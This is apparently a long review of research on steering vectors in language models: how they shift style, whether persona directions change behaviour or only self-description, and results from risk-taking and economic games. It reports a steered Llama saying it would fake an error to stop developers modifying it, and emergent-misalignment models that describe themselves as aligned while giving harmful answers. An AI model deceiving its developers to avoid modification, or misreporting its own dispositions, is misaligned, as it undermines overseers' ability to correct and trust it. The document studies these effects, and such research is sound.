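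Steering significantly shifted the measured dimension in 424 of 495 comparisons (86%), which covered three models, eleven behaviours and fifteen dimensions. Because a comparison can include thousands of pairs of answers, even a small shift can be significant, so the consistency of the shifts is more informative. Steering made answers more ambiguous in 94% of the comparisons for that dimension, more contradictory in 91% and more metaphorical in 76%. On a scale where 1 means that every pair that changed moved the same way, ambiguity averaged about 0.80, contradiction 0.75 and metaphor 0.37. These three features were uncommon, and the common ones moved less uniformly. Formality fell in 46% of comparisons and rose in 30%. Reasoning depth rose in Qwen and fell in the other two models.

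Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, correlated only weakly with these changes, never above 0.38 for any dimension. Researchers often use it to check that steering hasn't damaged a model's output, but a steered model can pass this check even though its style has changed.

Some of the shifts look like general damage from steering rather than the style of a particular trait. Metaphors became more common by about the same amount at every steering strength, including when steering away from the behaviour, and ambiguity rose for almost every behaviour in every model. Adarsh and colleagues didn't include a control direction of the same size, which would show how much of this happens with any steering. Changes in formality are more likely to be specific to particular vectors, since formality fell in some comparisons and rose in others.

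Steering sometimes changed both the model's decision and its manner. When asked whether it would fake an error to stop developers from modifying an older version of itself, the unsteered Llama refused in stiff professional prose, while the steered one joked about being perfect and said it would fake the error. In other cases steering changed only the manner. Qwen declined to endorse a utilitarian claim with and without steering, but the steered answer left out the philosophers that the unsteered one had cited.

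### Repairing the style

If steering changes style as a side effect, a second vector might change it back. To build one for formality, Adarsh and colleagues took unsteered answers that the judge had scored 2 for formality and others that it had scored 0, and subtracted the average activations. Then they steered with both vectors at once:

h → h + α·v_b ± k|α|·v_d

Here v_b is the behaviour vector, α is its dose, v_d is the style vector and k sets the strength of the correction. The sign is plus if steering removed the feature and minus if steering introduced it. One variant applied the correction at a different layer, and another first removed the component of v_d along v_b. All three versions worked about equally well.

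They tried the repair on six dimensions, in 11,833 cases where steering had moved an answer from one end of the scale to the other. The score returned to its unsteered value in 78% of cases. Removing a feature that steering had introduced worked more often (83%) than restoring one it had removed (74%). Evaluative language, meaning words that judge something good or bad, was the easiest to correct, at 93%. The repair restored lost reasoning depth in only 63% of cases and worked for repetition in only 48%.

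To see if the intended behaviour had survived, they checked whether the model still preferred the same one of the two answers, and it did in 92.8% of the successful repairs. Multiplying this by the repair success rate gives about 72% of attempts that both restored the style and kept the behaviour.

This estimate is probably optimistic. For each answer, the researchers raised k step by step until the judge's score matched, so noise in the scores had several chances to produce a match. They also reported the best of the three variants in each condition. When they read 484 of the successful repairs themselves, 74% were clean and 16% were repetitive.

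In one example, the repair brought back an explanation without reversing the model's choice. Qwen was asked whether it would accept a ten-dollar bill to end an argument between two people over it. Unsteered, it refused and gave reasons. Steered, it accepted in one sentence with no explanation. When the vector for reasoning depth was also added, it still accepted, but explained that a neutral third party could settle the dispute by taking the money.

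The experiment suggests that much of a text's style can change without reversing the preference that steering produced, so the behaviour vectors probably contain something besides style. But style and behaviour aren't fully separate, since adding formality back in Qwen reversed the model's preferred answer in 39% of the successful repairs. Qwen may associate formal language with its usual cautious answers, so that restoring the formality also restores the caution, though the experiment didn't test this. The experiment also measured behaviour only as which of two written answers the model prefers, which is much narrower than a disposition.

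Cosine similarities may also fail to show whether a vector will change the style of the output. In the middle layers, where the researchers steered, the behaviour vectors were almost perpendicular to the style vectors, and the overlap grew only in later layers. A vector that is almost perpendicular to the formality vector at the steered layer may therefore still make the output less formal. The evidence is limited because the researchers averaged the cosines over the style dimensions, so positive and negative values could have cancelled out.

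### Style modulation heads

Another approach is to look for the parts of the network that produce a persona. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, traced six persona vectors to a few attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and each layer of these models has about thirty. The personas were evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", a defeatist character.

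Researchers built a vector for each persona at every layer and compared its direction from one layer to the next. The direction shifted gradually in the early layers, turned sharply at the attention step of layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, and then stayed nearly constant. Steering the output of that attention step raised trait scores far more than steering the output of most other components.

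Within the layer, the researchers scored each head by the dot product of its contribution to the persona vector with the vector for the whole attention step. Each model had three heads that stood out for every persona, except hallucination in Qwen, for which they steered three heads in layer 19 instead. To test causation, they prompted Qwen to adopt a persona and set the outputs of the high-scoring heads to zero, starting with layer 20. Trait scores dropped sharply, but not when they zeroed random heads.

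Steering only these heads also harmed coherence less. Ordinary steering makes answers incoherent as its strength increases, so Izawa and colleagues measured the highest average trait score each method reached while coherence stayed at 80 or more out of 100. For humour in Qwen, steering the three heads reached 60.7, compared with 17.8 for steering the residual stream at the end of the layer. The tests covered both adding and removing each of six personas. Steering the heads gave the best result in 11 of these 12 conditions in Qwen and 9 in Llama. The three exceptions in Llama were amplifying evil, sycophancy and hallucination. For hallucination, steering the residual stream just after the attention step reached 56.3, compared with 38.5 for steering the heads.

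The researchers call these "style modulation heads" because they seem to change style with little effect on facts or on following instructions. The name fits some personas better than others. One of the prompts for "passionate" allows exclamation marks and another asks for vivid metaphors, while their opposites forbid both, so that vector includes style by design. The prompts for hallucination tell the model to invent facts when it doesn't know something, which changes content rather than style. Since the heads raise scores for both personas, they may affect what the model asserts as well as how it sounds. The scoring method also can't filter out tone, because a head scores highly for overlapping with the persona vector. If that vector includes tone, the search will find the heads that produce it.

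The main evidence that the heads don't affect content is that zeroing them didn't lower scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. But MMLU was poor at detecting damage in the same study. For every persona except hallucination, steering the residual stream changed the score by no more than 0.5%, even at doses that made the model's text incoherent. Somewhat better evidence is that zeroing the heads in layer 20 didn't impair instruction-following.

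Izawa and colleagues acknowledge that the heads affect more than style. When they amplified harmful personas through the heads, knowledge and instruction-following sometimes suffered more than with ordinary steering, and they concluded that harmful answers "are not just stylistic artifacts". "Persona heads" would be a more accurate name. Showing that the heads control style in particular would require steering them and finding that the tone changed while the advice or the facts did not. The heads may also be less localized in bigger models, since they appeared in several layers of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

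### Which traits steer well

If trait directions mostly captured style, we might expect stylistic traits to be the easiest to steer. The evidence is mixed. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested fifty behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and compared steering with telling the model to adopt each behaviour. An LLM judge scored the answers from 0 to 100.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
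|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception and sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates and vegans | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can amplify dispositions but can't supply knowledge, such as the facts of Curie's life. The low scores for public figures support the claim about knowledge. The claim about dispositions is less certain, because a talkative style alone could produce a high extraversion score. Steered answers were also much less coherent than prompted ones, averaging 49.3 against about 88. The paper is inconsistent about the ranking, since another passage reports that character types and style cues had the highest peaks, above personality traits.

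Steering gave uneven results for the fifth group, style and formatting cues. It worked well for double spacing but often scored below the prompting baseline for capital letters. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) similarly reports that low-level features such as emoji and punctuation had consistently lower success rates than more abstract concepts, across 150 concepts and three models with one to three billion parameters.

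This seems to conflict with the finding, in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, that formal tone and bullet points are among the easiest things to steer. The difference may depend on how much of the text a feature affects. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, which suits formality, a quality of the whole answer, much better than rhyme, which matters mainly at the ends of lines. Some stylistic features are therefore among the easiest to steer and others among the hardest. How easily a trait steers doesn't tell us whether its vector is stylistic, because a generous disposition and a warm tone could both run through a whole answer.

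Even vectors for pure style can work better on some tasks than others. The same study built its vectors from short general questions, then steered summaries and emails with them. Many became less effective, especially in summaries. Second-person narration and headings transferred badly in both models, while tweet style grew stronger. The study scored the summaries and emails with a different judge and scale, so some of the change may come from the measurement.

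A trait can also look hard to steer because the model already shows it. Zeng and colleagues call a trait "natural" when it scores at least 70 out of 100 without steering and gains no more than 10 points with it. In both of their models, all nine task-related traits, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural, and so were empathy and trustworthiness in a clinician. In Qwen3-8B, steering raised general traits such as sarcasm and humour by 21.4 points on average, and task-related traits by only 3.8. If a judge already rates a model as very kind, steering can't raise that score much, whatever the kindness vector contains. A difference in steerability between empathy and sarcasm therefore reflects the model's defaults as well as the vectors.

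Bas and Novak also tested whether better-separated examples make better vectors. Across the fifty behaviours, the gap between the two sets of examples had a correlation of −0.045 with the steered trait score, which is effectively zero. They describe this gap both as a distance between activations and as a difference in trait scores, so it is unclear which measure failed to predict the steered score. They tested only one model at one layer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* suggests that separation does matter when measured along the steering direction, as does how consistently the individual examples point the same way.

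If the result holds, it weakens a common reason for using extreme contrasts. Researchers might accept prompts that produce very different prose because they expect the larger gap to give a stronger vector. Bas and Novak found that adding examples helped because it allowed stronger steering before quality collapsed, and they recommend collecting more data over seeking the most distinct pairs. Closely matched examples might therefore give vectors that steer almost as strongly.

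### What human readers notice

Most of these scores come from LLM judges, but people usually perceive the same changes in emotional tone. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people. The researchers built a vector for each of six emotions from Reddit comments labeled by emotion, and used it to steer an uncensored version of Llama 3 8B at every layer. Participants read the answers without knowing the target emotion and rated how strongly each emotion came across on a scale from 0 to 7.

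| Target emotion | No steering | Strongest steering |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Steering made five of the six emotions more noticeable, and joy peaked at 4.63 just below the highest steering strength. The text stayed comprehensible at low strengths but became less so at higher ones, where the effects were strongest. Individual readers often disagreed, but the averages of ten readers were fairly reliable for every emotion except surprise.

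Readers also noticed emotions that the researchers hadn't targeted. They rated text steered toward anger as more disgusted and sadder, and text steered toward fear as sadder. An automatic emotion classifier's scores for the target emotions usually matched human ratings closely (average correlation 0.776), but the classifier missed much of this overlap. A researcher who relied on it alone could conclude that the vectors were more specific than they are.

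Smaller studies found similar agreement. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), five of the researchers each compared 200 pairs of texts for emotional expression and fluency. They broadly agreed with an LLM judge, although the margins between steering methods were smaller. Izawa and colleagues asked three people which of two answers showed more of a persona, and they agreed with the judge 92.8% of the time. That was an easy test, because the judge had scored one answer in each pair above 80 and the other between 10 and 30.

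Human ratings also don't show that the effects of steering last over several turns. *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) had three annotators rate emotionally supportive dialogue. They rated single replies significantly higher with steering of a specific part of the model than with prompting, but no comparison over several turns reached significance. With only 10 to 46 items per condition, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

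All these raters judged how a text came across. That works for joy or formality, where researchers want to change the expression itself. For altruism or honesty, an answer that only sounds as if it has the trait can mislead a human reader as easily as an LLM judge.

### Why tone doesn't settle the question

A vector that changes a model's tone may still capture the trait, since a model that had become more generous would probably also write more warmly. Steering can also disturb style for reasons unrelated to the examples used to build the vector. Adarsh and colleagues built their vectors from questions whose answers were often just "Yes" or "No", which have little prose style, but steering still changed the style of the output.

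A change of tone also doesn't show that the trait is present. Diallo and colleagues made text sound fearful, but they did not test, or need to test, whether the model would avoid risks. A vector named after caution could score highly just by making text sound fearful.

Suppose an unsteered model bluntly tells the woman with the spare room to refuse her brother. With a kindness vector added, the model might give the same advice more gently, or it might tell her just as bluntly to take him in. Only the second change would help him, and a reader who looked at tone alone would miss it.

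## Do directions that change a model's self-description also change its behaviour?

In a typical personality questionnaire, the model rates statements such as "I am the life of the party" from 1 to 5. Tone can't influence an answer that is only a number, so if steering along an extraversion direction raises those ratings, the direction affects more than phrasing. But the ratings are still self-reports, and a model that rates itself as generous might keep all the money when given the chance to share it.

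### Self-report and behaviour without steering

Researchers noticed this gap before anyone looked for it with steering. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 instruction-tuned models two questionnaires designed for people, one on the Big Five and one on self-regulation. The smallest model had 1.5 billion parameters and the largest with a published size had 405 billion. The models then did four tasks adapted from psychology. A card game measured risk-taking. In the sycophancy task, the model answered a moral dilemma, saw it again with a user's contrary opinion, and could keep or change its answer. The other two tasks covered social stereotypes and honesty, defined as how well the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy.

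Research on people suggests how the questionnaire scores should relate to behaviour on the tasks. For example, people with more self-control tend to take fewer risks. In the models, only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people, where chance would give 50%. Only the largest Qwen model, with 235 billion parameters, clearly beat chance, at 82%. GPT-4o reached 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, but 50% was within their margins of error.

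Han and colleagues also told the models to adopt an agreeable persona. Questionnaire scores were much better than sycophancy scores at identifying which runs had used it. In one version of the prompt, each additional standard deviation of self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 50. An additional standard deviation of sycophancy multiplied them by only 1.03, and by no more than about 1.4 in any of three versions. A persona with strong self-regulation likewise changed the questionnaire scores but had no reliable effect on the card game.

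One possible explanation is that questionnaires for people suit models badly. Agreeableness may make a person give way to others for reasons that don't apply to a model, so a missing link between a model's agreeableness score and how readily it gives way needn't mean that self-report is uninformative. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, using 300 new items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five consistent factors, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

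To measure behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 answers to ordinary user requests. Three LLM judges rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. Across models, the judges' ratings had an average correlation of 0.51 with the human ratings, compared with only 0.09 for the models' self-descriptions. The human ratings were noisy, but a perfect self-report could still have reached a correlation of 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the factor. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded.

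Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but models that called themselves verbose didn't write noticeably more words (a correlation of 0.12). A true correlation of 0.40 is also hard to tell from zero with only 25 models, and Contreras estimates that confirming it would take about 50 models.

The self-reports didn't even agree with one another. The questionnaire covered the same habits in two formats, statements to rate and short scenarios with four possible responses, but the models' rankings on the two were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07.

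For responsiveness, the models' self-reports agreed better with the LLM judges (0.53) than with the human raters (0.18). This is a single comparison, which Contreras treats as suggestive. If it holds up, it is a problem for work on trait directions, which relies heavily on LLM judges. Judges and models may share an idea of how a helpful assistant describes itself, and could therefore agree about a trait that people don't see in the model's answers.

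### Steering a questionnaire with Big Five directions

Steering can test whether a direction that changes the self-description also changes anything else. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, researchers had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. They then gave the model each character's self-description along with general questions, recorded its activations, and used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted the characters' scores on each trait.

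The researchers steered the model along the extraversion direction and asked it to pick the five statements that suited it best from a list of five outgoing and five reserved ones. With the most reliable version of the direction, the model chose outgoing statements when steered one way and reserved statements when steered the other. The test was partly circular, since half of the statements came from the questionnaire that the researchers had used to build the direction.

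Steering had no visible effect when the prompt also described an extraverted character. It also seemed to change little when the model wrote about a difficult decision or replied to an unhappy customer, though the researchers judged this by reading the answers without scoring them. They suggest that the customer-service setting may have overridden the steering, as the character description did, or that personality shows only subtly in such answers. The model has 70 billion parameters, about nine times as many as the models in most steering experiments, so the difference between questionnaires and other tasks isn't limited to very small models. None of these tests required the model to make a choice with consequences.

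### Measuring self-report and behaviour under the same steering

Kocielnik and colleagues compared self-description with behaviour for risk-taking in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B, using a questionnaire and a gambling game. The two need different prompts, which could by themselves make the answers disagree. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers added the same vector to the activations at the same relative strength in both settings.

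The model played two gambling games from psychology. In the Columbia Card Task, a player faces 32 face-down cards and knows how many of them are loss cards. Each safe card earns points, but a loss card brings a large penalty and ends the round. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a virtual balloon earns money, but the player loses the money if they pump past the unknown point at which the balloon bursts. The model had to say in advance how many cards it would turn over or how many times it would pump.

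The researchers didn't sample an answer. They read the probability that the model gave to each possible number and calculated

log P(more than half of the maximum) − log P(half or less)

so a higher score means more risk-taking.

The researchers also used two questionnaires. The Big Five Inventory has 44 self-descriptions, none of which mentions risk. Human risk-takers tend to score high on openness and extraversion and low on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, so the researchers combined the model's five scores according to that pattern. The other questionnaire, DOSPERT, lists 30 risky activities, such as betting a day's income at the horse races, and the model rates how likely it would be to do each one.

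The steering directions came from nine methods, which the researchers grouped into four families:

- Two methods used **task instructions**. One contrasted a command to take maximum risks and flip as many cards as possible with a command to be extremely cautious. The other used first-person statements of intention, such as intending to follow a gain-seeking strategy.
- Two used **the model's own choices**, with no description of risk-taking at all. The researchers showed the model many versions of a game, ranked them by how far it would go in each, and contrasted its activations on the high-ranked versions with those on the low-ranked ones.
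- Three used **descriptions of a risk-taking person**, such as someone who bets a large sum on a single hand of cards. One of these was the simplified persona-vector recipe.
- Two used **Big Five profiles**, which described an outgoing, imaginative and careless person without mentioning risk.

For each model, the researchers also steered with eight random control directions of the same size. They measured each effect as the difference between steering towards risk and steering away from it, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across the random directions. They counted an effect only if it exceeded the random average by at least 3.5 of these standard deviations in the intended direction. Each figure combines 20 conditions with different prompts, layers and wordings.

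| Source of the direction | Median effect on the games | Median effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |

### Trait descriptions changed only the self-report

The five methods based on trait descriptions were tried in four models with two questionnaires and two games, giving 40 tests of self-report and 40 of behaviour. The directions passed the threshold in 31 of the self-report tests and in none of the behavioural ones. Steered models described themselves as bigger risk-takers but played the games about as they would have under random steering.

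Weak steering doesn't seem to explain this. The researchers increased the dose to eight times its usual level for four of the five methods, and the average effect on the games still stayed between 0 and 1.3 units. Some individual results passed the threshold at high doses, but several of those went the wrong way. For example, Qwen became more cautious in the card game under three of the "risk-seeking" directions.

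Putting the same trait descriptions in the system prompt typically changed the model's answers about 11 times as much as steering did. But behaviour accounted for only about 15% of the change from trait descriptions, compared with about half of the change from task instructions. As in Han and colleagues' persona experiments, describing a character to the model mostly changed its self-description.

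It isn't clear that the self-report changed in a way specific to risk, either. Directions from descriptions of a risk-taker affected the Big Five questionnaire, which never mentions risk, about as much (7.1 units) as DOSPERT, which is entirely about risk (5.8 units). The persona vector raised self-reported conscientiousness along with every other Big Five score, although conscientious people tend to take fewer risks and the answers used to build the vector portrayed the risk-taker as disorganised.

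Those answers also differed in tone. When asked about a free afternoon, the risk-seeking Qwen began "Oh, I love a good free afternoon!" and talked about skateboard tricks, while the cautious one wrote in stiff, orderly sentences that it preferred something safe and predictable. A vector built from such answers could easily make the model describe itself more enthusiastically without changing how many cards it turns over.

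If this generalises beyond risk-taking, a trait direction that passes a questionnaire test may represent only how the model describes itself. That would be more than sentence style, since the direction changes numerical ratings, but it would not be a disposition.

### The model's own choices gave a habit for one game

By contrast, directions derived from the model's own choices had little effect on self-report but passed the threshold in all 16 behavioural tests, with by far the largest effects in the study. A researcher who looked only at the games might conclude that these directions had captured an appetite for risk.

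But the directions hardly worked outside the game they came from. With one method, for example, a direction built from the card game shifted behaviour by 0.85 on the log scale in that game and by 0.12 in the balloon game. A direction built from the balloon game shifted behaviour by 1.63 in that game and by 0.03 in the card game. Across both methods and all four models, the directions kept only 7% of their effect when applied to the other game. Someone with a general taste for risk should show it in both games, since each involves deciding how far to go before stopping.

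One possible reason is how the researchers built these directions. They contrasted game boards on which the model would turn over many cards with boards on which it would turn over few, and those boards presumably differed in how good the odds were. A player who turns over 20 cards when one is a loss card, and three when ten are, is no bolder on the first board than on the second. The directions may therefore partly represent how good the board is, in which case steering along them would make the model treat a bad board as a good one. This would explain both the strong effect and the poor transfer, but the study didn't test it.

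A direction that changes the model's decisions may therefore capture only a habit or a judgement tied to one task.

### Removing the shortcuts from task instructions

Only the task instructions seemed to affect both behaviour and self-report. They passed the threshold in 11 of 16 behavioural tests and 24 of 32 self-report tests. Most of the effect on DOSPERT came from the first-person statements of intention, which already resemble questionnaire answers.

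To find out how much of the effect came from shortcuts, such as the cue to choose large numbers, the researchers built twelve more directions that captured surface features of the games and questionnaires. One contrasted "Always turn over many cards" with "few cards". Another contrasted large and small numbers in answers to everyday questions, such as how many copies to print. Others contrasted a rating-scale format with ordinary prose, or agreement with a questionnaire item and disagreement.

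They then removed whatever each steering vector had in common with these twelve directions, which is called projecting them out. Suppose that the steering vector is (3, 4) and a shortcut direction of length one is (0, 1). The vector's projection on the shortcut is 4, so we subtract 4 × (0, 1) and get (3, 0), which is perpendicular to the shortcut. With twelve shortcuts that overlap, the researchers first replaced them with perpendicular directions of length one, q₁ to q₁₂, that cover the same space. Then they calculated

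v → v − Σ (v · qᵢ) qᵢ

at each layer and steered with what was left.

Without the shortcuts, the task instructions kept only 32% of their effect on the games (margin of error 18% to 47%), or 14% under another way of averaging the same results. The remaining effect didn't pass the threshold at any dose from half to eight times the usual one. The model's own choices kept 74% of their effect on the games. All three families that had changed self-report kept about 65% of their effect on it. The task instructions now behaved like trait descriptions, changing the self-report but not the choices.

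Most of the loss came from the directions about quantity. Removing only the format directions made no difference. The "many cards" direction, which contained no word for risk, gain or loss, shifted play in the card game about 50% further than the command to take maximum risks did.

A small overlap accounted for much of the effect. In one comparison, removing the overlap shortened a task-instruction vector by 5% but reduced its effect on the games by 59%. A vector shortened by 5% this way has a cosine of only about 0.31 with the removed space, an overlap that a researcher might reasonably dismiss as minor.

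Removing the direction for "many" may also remove part of the real trait, because players take risks in the card game by turning over more cards. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that the quantity cues may express part of the intended strategy. However, the list of twelve shortcuts is incomplete, and any that the researchers missed would still be inflating the 32%. A game in which the risky choice was the smaller number would help distinguish risk-taking from a preference for large numbers, because that preference would then make the model look cautious.

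### Nearly perpendicular directions

The directions that changed behaviour had little geometric similarity to those that changed self-report. The absolute cosine similarity between two directions was on average 0.41 higher when both affected the same measure than when they affected different ones. Differences between families explained 60% of the variation in these similarities, while differences between models explained under 1%.

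If two directions are perpendicular, adding one to the activations doesn't change the projection on the other, at least at the layer where it is added. To check whether the small remaining overlap mattered, the researchers removed from each steering vector everything it shared with the families that changed the other measure. The vectors kept 92% to 102% of their effects. The two kinds of trait description, by contrast, depended heavily on what they shared with other self-report directions. After the researchers removed everything the risk-taker descriptions shared with the Big Five profiles and the task instructions, the descriptions kept only 7% of their effect on self-report.

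The same experiment showed that directions which are separate at the steered layer can depend on the same processing later. When the researchers removed the twelve shortcut directions from the model's activations at every layer, instead of from the steering vector, steering had almost no effect on self-report. Removing twelve random directions left the effect intact. But removing the shortcuts also changed the unsteered answers, so it may simply have disrupted the model's ability to give a number.

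Even random directions are usually close to perpendicular, so the separation is weak evidence, especially when the directions come from different kinds of text. Most of the trait descriptions came from activations over neutral passages, while the model's own choices came from the moment of decision in a game, so some of the separation may reflect this difference in source. The researchers point out that the same text given as a prompt ranked the methods in a similar order (a correlation of 0.62), but this supports the gap between self-report and behaviour more than it supports the geometric separation.

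Kocielnik and colleagues also found that steering can move self-report and behaviour in opposite directions, so a cautious self-description doesn't guarantee cautious decisions.

Models can show a similar mismatch without any steering. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B separately on six narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code and risky financial advice. Such training can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

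The researchers then showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more. Models trained on bad financial, medical or extreme-sports advice chose the misaligned one 96% to 100% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, security or legal data always chose the aligned one, yet the security and legal models gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts to 97% and 92% of test questions, respectively. When the insecure-code model had to choose between its own answer and a substitute, it recognised its mild answers 97% of the time but its very harmful ones only 14% of the time.

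In a preliminary analysis, the direction for harmful behaviour and the direction for self-assessment were nearly perpendicular in all of these models, including the three whose self-descriptions matched their behaviour. Perpendicular directions mean that behaviour and self-assessment can change separately, but some kinds of training change both, so a model's self-report can still be accurate. The split between the two groups of models also appeared in initial tests on Llama 3.1 70B.

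### What a changed self-rating measures

If steering changes a self-rating, the steering may have changed an internal state that the model then reported. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested whether self-ratings work this way. Eight models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, each had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After each turn, the researchers asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was, and left the question and answer out of the rest of the conversation. They compared the ratings with projections of the model's activations onto directions for the same four states, which they built from answers that the model wrote in character.

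The rating was only weakly related to the projection over the reply before the question. Even among the cases with a clear positive relationship, that projection explained just 2% of the variation in the rating. The projection at the start of the model's answer explained 13.6% in the corresponding cases.

Asking the question changed the projection, typically by about three standard deviations, and a neutral question about the length of the last reply changed it by just as much. The projection at the start of the answer may also partly represent the number the model is about to give, so even the stronger relationship is hard to interpret.

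Steering along the directions changed the ratings in the expected way for 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. The researchers also tried 20 random directions in the two smallest Llama models, where only four of the eight effects were larger than all of the random ones. A rating was related more strongly to its own state's direction than to those for the other three states in only nine of the 32 combinations.

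A direction can therefore influence a self-rating simply because the model uses it when choosing the number. This helps explain how the trait descriptions in the risk study could change the questionnaires without changing the games. Martorell and Bianchi didn't test decisions, and they used a single wording for each question, so other ways of asking might work better.

### How far the risk-taking result extends

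The risk-taking study is the most direct comparison of self-report and behaviour under steering, but it covers only one trait. In people, too, questionnaires about risk tend to agree with one another, while gambling tasks correlate only weakly with the questionnaires and with each other. A gap between self-report and behaviour in language models might therefore be due to the trait as much as to the steering directions. Altruism, which researchers have tested by steering models in economic games, could give a different result.

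The behavioural tests were also narrow. Each was a single decision that the model announced in advance, so they don't show what a steered model would do over a long task in which it had to bear its losses. The balloon game worked especially poorly because the models rarely answered it with a plain number. Valid answers received only about 4% of the probability, and the researchers calculated the scores from that share. The DOSPERT results are also less certain than the others, because dividing by the random directions' effects made the four models less comparable on that questionnaire instead of more.

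The experiment was also a weak test of the original persona-vector method, because it used a simplified recipe with no judge filter. Kocielnik and colleagues used questions written to bring out the Big Five, some of them about planning and deadlines, so the answers mixed risk-taking with disorganisation. The researchers also left this vector out of the experiment with higher doses. The full method, with questions about risk, might affect how the model plays the games.

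All four models have seven or eight billion parameters. Larger models may connect their self-descriptions to their choices more closely, and the result for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model is weak evidence that they do. Contreras found little sign of this among models that included several leading commercial systems, but that study only compared models and didn't steer any. Outside researchers can't steer the strongest commercial systems because they don't have access to the activations, so for now only the companies that run those systems could repeat the risk-taking experiment on them.

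## Does steering change decisions or only the talk about them?

Kocielnik and colleagues measured self-description in one task and risk-taking in another. An economic game can show both a decision and the talk about it in a single answer, because the model names a sum of money and then explains the choice. Sun and Zhang used such games to test their altruism vector in Qwen 2.5-7B.

### The games study

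Sun and Zhang built their vectors from answers to moral dilemmas rather than from games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 dilemmas on topics such as charitable giving, helping coworkers and volunteering. Qwen answered each one under five instructions that favoured altruism and five that favoured self-interest, which gave 500 answers. The rest of the method followed the persona-vector recipe, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

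They built a forgiveness vector in the same way. The instructions against forgiveness recommended accountability, healthy scepticism and protecting oneself from further harm, not revenge, so the contrast was roughly between a conciliatory adviser and a prudent one.

The model then played six games against another player:

| Game | What the model decides |
|---|---|
| Dictator | How much of $100 to give to the other player, who has no say |
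| Ultimatum | How much of $100 to offer a player who can refuse, leaving both with nothing |
| Trust | How much of $100 to send to a player who receives triple the sum and may return some |
| Apology | How much to pay a player to whom it has already cost $100 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Whether to cooperate or defect |
| Overfishing | How many fish to take from a shared lake that collapses if the two take over 100 |

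Sun and Zhang measured each answer in three ways. GPT-4.1-mini rated how strongly the answer expressed the trait, they calculated the answer's projection on the vector, and GPT-4.1-mini extracted the decision, such as the number of dollars. They steered at strengths from −5 to 5 but relied mostly on −3 to 3 because the text deteriorated outside that range.

### Evidence that the decisions change

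In the Dictator Game, the model gave away $15 on average without steering. At a steering strength of 3, it gave as much as $55, more than half of what it had. Offers also rose in the Ultimatum and Apology games. The model's explanations changed too. In the Dictator Game, the word "kind" went from appearing once in fifty answers without steering to about once per answer at a strength of 3, while "utility" fell from once in five answers to once in fifty.

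This is good evidence that the vector changes more than the tone, because the other player receives the $55 whatever explanation the model gives, and the vector came from a different kind of task. The vector also seems to concern the model's own conduct more than human kindness in general. The researchers built another vector from optimistic and pessimistic statements about how other people behave, and it had a larger effect than the altruism vector on the model's predictions of what the other player would give.

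The size of the effect is less certain. Sun and Zhang compared steering with no steering, but not with a random vector of the same size. The model also gave more in the Dictator and Ultimatum games when they steered it strongly *away* from altruism, so strong steering in any direction may account for some of the extra giving. In all three games for which they report sums, the generous choice is the larger number, so a vector that favoured large numbers would produce the same pattern, as the "many cards" direction did in the risk-taking study. The Overfishing game could have separated altruism from a preference for large numbers, because a considerate player takes fewer fish, but for that game they report the judge's ratings and not the catch.

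### Where the talk and the choices separate

In the Apology Game, the judge's ratings tripled between no steering and a strength of 5, but the payment rose by only 50%. The two scales aren't directly comparable, since a rating of 60 needn't mean three times as much generosity as a rating of 20. Still, the model's words clearly raised the judge's ratings more than the payment alone would have justified.

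The forgiveness results are harder to explain away, because ratings and choices moved in opposite directions. Sun and Zhang tested the vector in eight scenarios, such as one in which the other player had kept all the money in an earlier Trust Game. Steering towards forgiveness raised the ratings in all the games. But the model's choices became less forgiving in the Trust Game, in a game about choosing a partner, and in one where the model could pay $5 to make a player lose $15 for taking more than a fair share.

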